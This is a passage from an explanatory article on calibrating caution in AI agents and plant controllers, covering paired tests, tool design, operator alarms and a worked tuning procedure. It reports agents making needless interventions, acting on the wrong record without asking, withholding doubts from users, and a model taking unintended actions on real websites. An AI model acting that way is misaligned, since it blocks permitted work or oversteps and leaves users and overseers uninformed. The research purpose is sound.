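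Suppose one controller stops in 80 percent of harmful cases and 20 percent of sound ones. Its discrimination is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and its threshold is 0. Another stops in 50 percent of harmful cases and 4.6 percent of sound ones. Its discrimination is also 1.68, but its threshold is 0.84. The second controller recognises danger as well as the first and differs only in needing more evidence before it stops.

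A humility parameter mainly changes the threshold for stopping. With the strong instruction, Opus's discrimination hardly moved, from 1.73 to 1.77, so nearly all its extra restraint came from stopping more often in general. Gemini 3 Flash's discrimination rose from 1.49 to 1.90. The highest value among the 17 models was 2.06, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model would need 2.56 to get 90 percent of cases right both when it should stop and when it should proceed, and changing the threshold can't make up the difference.

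### Results on newer models

Other tests cover some of the models released since AgentAbstain. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested four models, including GPT-6 Astra, on problems such as choosing a flat for a group when one person's preference is unknown. The model should ask about that preference if it would change which flat is best, and otherwise choose without asking. Software calculated the right decision for each of 4,320 tasks, half of which called for action.

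GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6 percent of the tasks and in both halves of 85.6 percent of the pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 were needless interventions on tasks where it should have acted. It erred on 14 percent of those tasks and less than 1 percent of the others, the opposite of the pattern in AgentAbstain. However, these were written problems with no tools, so the two results don't show that newer models have become too cautious in general. On a separate set of 540 pairs, wording the tasks to state exactly what the answer had to contain raised GPT-6 Astra's paired score from 76.7 to 98.3 percent.

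Pochampally compared what models recommend with what they do. All ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, asked the user less often when carrying out a task with tools than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5 percent of its judgements and 4.2 percent of its tool-using runs. The tool-using test also hid the proposed action and never mentioned permission, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Engineers should therefore test a controller in the form they will deploy. They should also isolate the test from real systems, because Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

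### What an agent's tools reveal

An agent can tell two cases apart only if its tools show the difference. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents instructions such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations matched that name, and varied what the search returned. The figures show how often agents acted without asking. The newer models are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

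| Search result | 36 earlier models | Three newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Only one reservation exists | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two exist, and the search lists both | 20% | 0% |
| Two exist, and the search shows one and gives a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two exist, and the search shows one with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |

The newer models looked up the second reservation whenever a count showed there was one, but when nothing indicated that it existed, they acted about as often as they would have with only one reservation.

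Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can look up is the same in both cases of a pair, its chance of getting the pair right is at most 25 percent unless it asks a question. Until it asks, it must act with the same probability, a, in both cases, so its chance of getting both right is a(1 − a). Telling agents to be more careful reduced how often they acted by about the same amount whether there was one record or two.

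Changing the tool works better. In simulated retail conversations, the researchers added a second customer with the same name and postal code. When the search returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. Requiring the customer's street before the search returned any account eliminated this error when the customer knew the street and answered truthfully. With this check, agents completed 66.5 percent of tasks, compared with 66.0 percent when only one customer had that name. A designer should make this kind of change before adjusting a humility parameter, because it prevents errors without slowing the agent down.

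In the same study, researchers gave 13 of the earlier models a tool to undo any changes they made. Models that had been holding back then acted more often. The study's standard allows an agent to act on an unsettled assumption if it tells the user about the doubt while the action is still reversible, but 11 of the 12 models that acted disclosed the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted. This single test, which did not include the newer models, suggests that a designer who allows reversible actions without a check should have separate software notify the user, since the undo is useless if nobody learns that it is needed.

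### Doubts that never reach the user

*Accurate but Not Humble* tracked doubts through longer tasks by comparing runs with and without conflicting information. Mentions of the conflicting answers clustered in the first tenth of a run, but the agents often failed to follow up or to mention the conflict at the end. Agents disclosed less in the more accurate combinations of model and task. On a fitted curve, the share of wrong answers that came with an admission of doubt fell from about 38 percent at low accuracy to under 10 percent at high accuracy.

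The researchers then added a clause in which they asked agents to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. On one set of research questions, the share of GPT-5's wrong answers flagged as uncertain rose from 1.6 to 60.7 percent, while its accuracy fell from 30.1 to 23.2 percent. This measure covers only wrong answers, so an agent that flagged every answer would score 100 percent. A designer would also need to count the right answers flagged as uncertain before deciding whether the clause was worth the lost accuracy.

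### When waiting is the danger

On a power grid, failing to act can cause damage, as the poor results of do-nothing agents show. Some emergencies leave no time for approval. Protective relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, before a person could read an alert. Overloads can develop more slowly, and the value of a check then depends on how quickly someone answers.

Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect in 15 minutes and the controller needs 2 minutes to reroute the power, which leaves the operator 13 minutes to approve the plan. If operators take longer than that in 20 percent of cases and losing the line costs 10,000, waiting for approval has an expected cost of 2,000. Suppose also that the controller's plan is wrong 5 percent of the time, that a wrong plan also costs 10,000, and that an operator would catch 90 percent of the mistakes. The check then saves at most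 0.05 × 0.9 × 10,000 = 450, so the controller should act without waiting for approval.

An earlier warning can make the check worthwhile. If the controller alerts the operator half an hour sooner and late answers fall to 1 percent of cases, waiting costs only 100. The 2021 edition of Learning to Run a Power Network, a competition for grid-control agents, tested this kind of alarm. Agents could warn a simulated operator in advance when their confidence in an action was low, and each alarm used part of a limited attention budget.

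An alarm needs its own test, using pairs of nearly identical grid states, one that the agent can handle and one that it can't. The test should count late alarms as missed. If alarms precede 40 of 50 failures, but 10 of those alarms leave the operator less than 13 minutes to act, the useful rate is 60 percent, not 80. An alarm triggered by low confidence will miss failures in which the agent is confidently wrong, so the operator needs a separate alarm based on measured line loads.

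### A tuning procedure

A builder can choose a setting as follows:

1. Collect pairs from situations the controller will really meet, and group them by type of action. Include emergencies in which delay causes harm. Set some pairs aside for a final test.
2. Keep the policy fixed and run every pair at several settings of the parameter. If the controller's choices are partly random, run each pair several times.
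3. Count the missed and needless checks at each setting.
4. Put a price on both errors, using the rule for when a check pays for itself.
5. Multiply the error rates by how often harmful and sound proposals occur in operation. Half the cases in a paired test are harmful, but in a real plant the share is usually far smaller.
6. Choose the setting with the lowest total cost. For irreversible actions, first rule out any setting that misses more than a fixed limit.
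7. Confirm the choice on the pairs set aside, because the best of several settings will look better than it is.
8. Repeat the procedure after each policy update, and after any change to the sensors or tools.

In this invented example, engineers test a gate at three values of β on 200 pairs. A harmful action loses 500 points. A check loses 2 points and catches 90 percent of harmful actions. Needless checks sometimes block sound actions, which loses another 1 point per needless check on average. Failing to check a harmful action therefore loses an average of 0.9 × 500 − 2 = 448 points compared with checking it, and a needless check loses 3. In operation, 20 of every 1,000 proposals from the controller are harmful and 980 are sound.

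| β (invented example) | Missed, of 200 | Needless, of 200 | Cost of missed checks per 1,000 proposals | Cost of needless checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 (20%) | 6 (3%) | 1,792 | 88 | 1,880 |
| 1 | 16 (8%) | 24 (12%) | 717 | 353 | 1,070 |
| 2 | 6 (3%) | 80 (40%) | 269 | 1,176 | 1,445 |

β = 1 is the best of the three values. With the same test results, β = 0.5 would be best if fewer than about 0.5 percent of proposals were harmful, and β = 2 would be best if more than about 3.6 percent were. Engineers therefore need a reasonable estimate of the share of harmful proposals, which they can get by having someone inspect a random sample. They also need enough pairs, because with 6 misses in 200, the true miss rate at β = 2 could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 6 percent.

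The results with added instructions show why step 8 is necessary. The same wording raised Gemini 3 Flash's paired accuracy by 23 points and lowered Opus 4.7's by 8. A policy update can similarly change a controller's behavior, and the old setting may then be too cautious or not cautious enough.

### One parameter or several

A single β for both learning and acting would be simple to explain and adjust, but it would affect each differently. If an action has an uncertainty of 3, β = 1 lowers its value by 3 when the controller ranks actions. If the controller also subtracts 3 from its learning target at every step, the penalties accumulate through the value of the next state. With a discount factor of 0.9, they add up to 3 / (1 − 0.9), or 30.

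Too much caution in learning keeps the controller from discovering better actions, a loss that may not become obvious for months, while too much caution in acting takes up staff time immediately. Irreversible actions also need more caution than reversible ones.

Designers can share one measure of uncertainty, as General Electric's wind-turbine patent does, and give each use its own setting. A reasonable minimum is one setting for updates, one for reversible actions and one for the check before irreversible actions. More settings would fit the plant better but take longer to test. With three values per setting, three settings give 27 combinations and nine give 19,683. The action settings are easier to tune while the policy is fixed, and the update settings are easier to compare over longer training runs in a simulator.

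### When caution should relax

As data accumulate, the penalty for uncertainty shrinks even if β stays the same. The plant shutdown has an estimated value of 110 and an uncertainty of 12, so at β = 1 its pessimistic value is 98, below the baseline's 100. Four times as many relevant records would roughly halve the uncertainty to 6 and raise the pessimistic value to 104. Also halving β would count the same evidence twice, reducing the penalty from 12 to 3.

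The new records must cover shutdowns in similar conditions. A thousand uneventful set-point changes don't show that a shutdown is safe, and neither does a long period without accidents if the gate blocked every risky proposal. The designer should lower β itself only when a new paired test supports it, for example because sound proposals have become more common or needless checks more harmful. After a policy update, a new season or a replaced sensor, the setting should return to its more cautious value until the test has been repeated.

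### Signs that the setting is wrong

If the humility setting is too high, the controller mostly uses the baseline and stops collecting data on the actions it avoids. Engineers approve nearly every request, although fatigue can also cause this, and operators start looking for ways around the gate.

If the setting is too low, staff often have to reverse the controller's actions, and results keep falling below the pessimistic values. At β = 1, about 16 percent of results should fall below those values if errors are normally distributed and the uncertainty estimate covers the full spread of results. That is 32 out of 200 actions, and chance alone would usually keep the count between 22 and 42. The count may be somewhat higher because the controller tends to choose actions whose value it overestimates, but a count of 60 would mean that the uncertainty estimates or β are too small.

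Everyday records don't show how unchecked actions turned out or what blocked ones would have achieved. Engineers can sample both by checking a random 5 percent of the actions that would normally go ahead unchecked, and by letting the controller carry out, under supervision, a few of the reversible actions it would normally hold back. If missed checks and needless checks are both rising in these samples, the controller has become worse at telling sound actions from harmful ones, and changing β will only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. Engineers should then look for a failing sensor, a change in the plant or a bad policy update.
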